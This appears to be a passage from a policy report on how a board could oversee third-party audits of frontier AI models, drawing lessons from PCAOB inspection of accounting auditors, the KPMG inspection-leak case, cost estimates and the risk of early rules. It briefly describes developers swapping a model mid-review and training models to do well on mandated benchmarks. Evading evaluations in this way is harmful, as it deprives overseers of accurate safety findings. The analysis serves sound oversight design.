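Serious faults are still common after two decades of inspections. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, up from 40% the year before. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

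Auditors can also cheat on inspections. Staff at the accountancy firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the paperwork in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The lists came from people who moved between the PCAOB and KPMG. This is a good argument for requiring a waiting period before people switch between such jobs in AI, where the same few experts already move between developers and evaluators.

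A board would find it harder to oversee auditors in AI than in accounting. Accounting has detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and inspectors can check whether an auditor applied them. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI lacks sufficiently detailed, generally accepted audit criteria. If two evaluators disagree about whether Ostrey's model could help plan an attack, the board may be unable to tell which one did poor work.

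An AI developer can also replace its model during a review, whereas a company's accounts for 2025 do not change while the auditor reads them. Expertise is scarcer than in financial auditing, so a board that hired 30 people able to inspect audits of frontier models might take many of them from the auditors it was meant to supervise.

Overseeing AI audits is easier in one respect, because there are fewer of them. The PCAOB oversees the audits of thousands of companies and can inspect only a fraction. With six large developers, an AI board could repeat part of every audit. At the paper's estimate of about $1 million for an AAL-2 review, repeating all six in full would cost around $6 million a year, very little compared with what these companies spend.

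### The risk of making rules too early

The British argument that early legal duties could lock in poor methods applies here too. If a law required today's benchmarks, developers would train their models to do well on them, and the audits would become less informative each year. A demanding test may also become far too easy within a year.

Accreditation could also favour large firms. A big accountancy company can afford lawyers, quality manuals and fees much more easily than a non-profit with 20 researchers. The small firms that left accounting were often the weaker ones, but some of the best AI evaluators are small, so the same pressure could drive out those who are needed most. Desai raises a related concern that small developers might not be able to afford an expensive audit.

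Brundage and colleagues reply that the law should set goals without prescribing methods. A rule could require auditors to test safeguards against skilled attackers, for instance, without naming a benchmark. Their tiered accreditation would let a small team qualify in one speciality and work under a larger lead auditor. This partly addresses the objection about size, but a small team that can work only as a subcontractor is less free to publish conclusions the lead auditor dislikes.

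Waiting also causes problems, because developers and auditors are already signing contracts, and terms that seem normal this winter will be harder to change once everyone is used to them. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

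Some rules carry little risk of locking in a bad method because they don't require agreement on how to test a model. For example, a law could require auditors to disclose their scope, access, income and recent jobs, forbid payment that depends on the result, and let an inspector see their working papers. Licensing auditors is a bigger step, and it would be easier to justify after inspectors had compared a few dozen audits and could show which methods found real faults.
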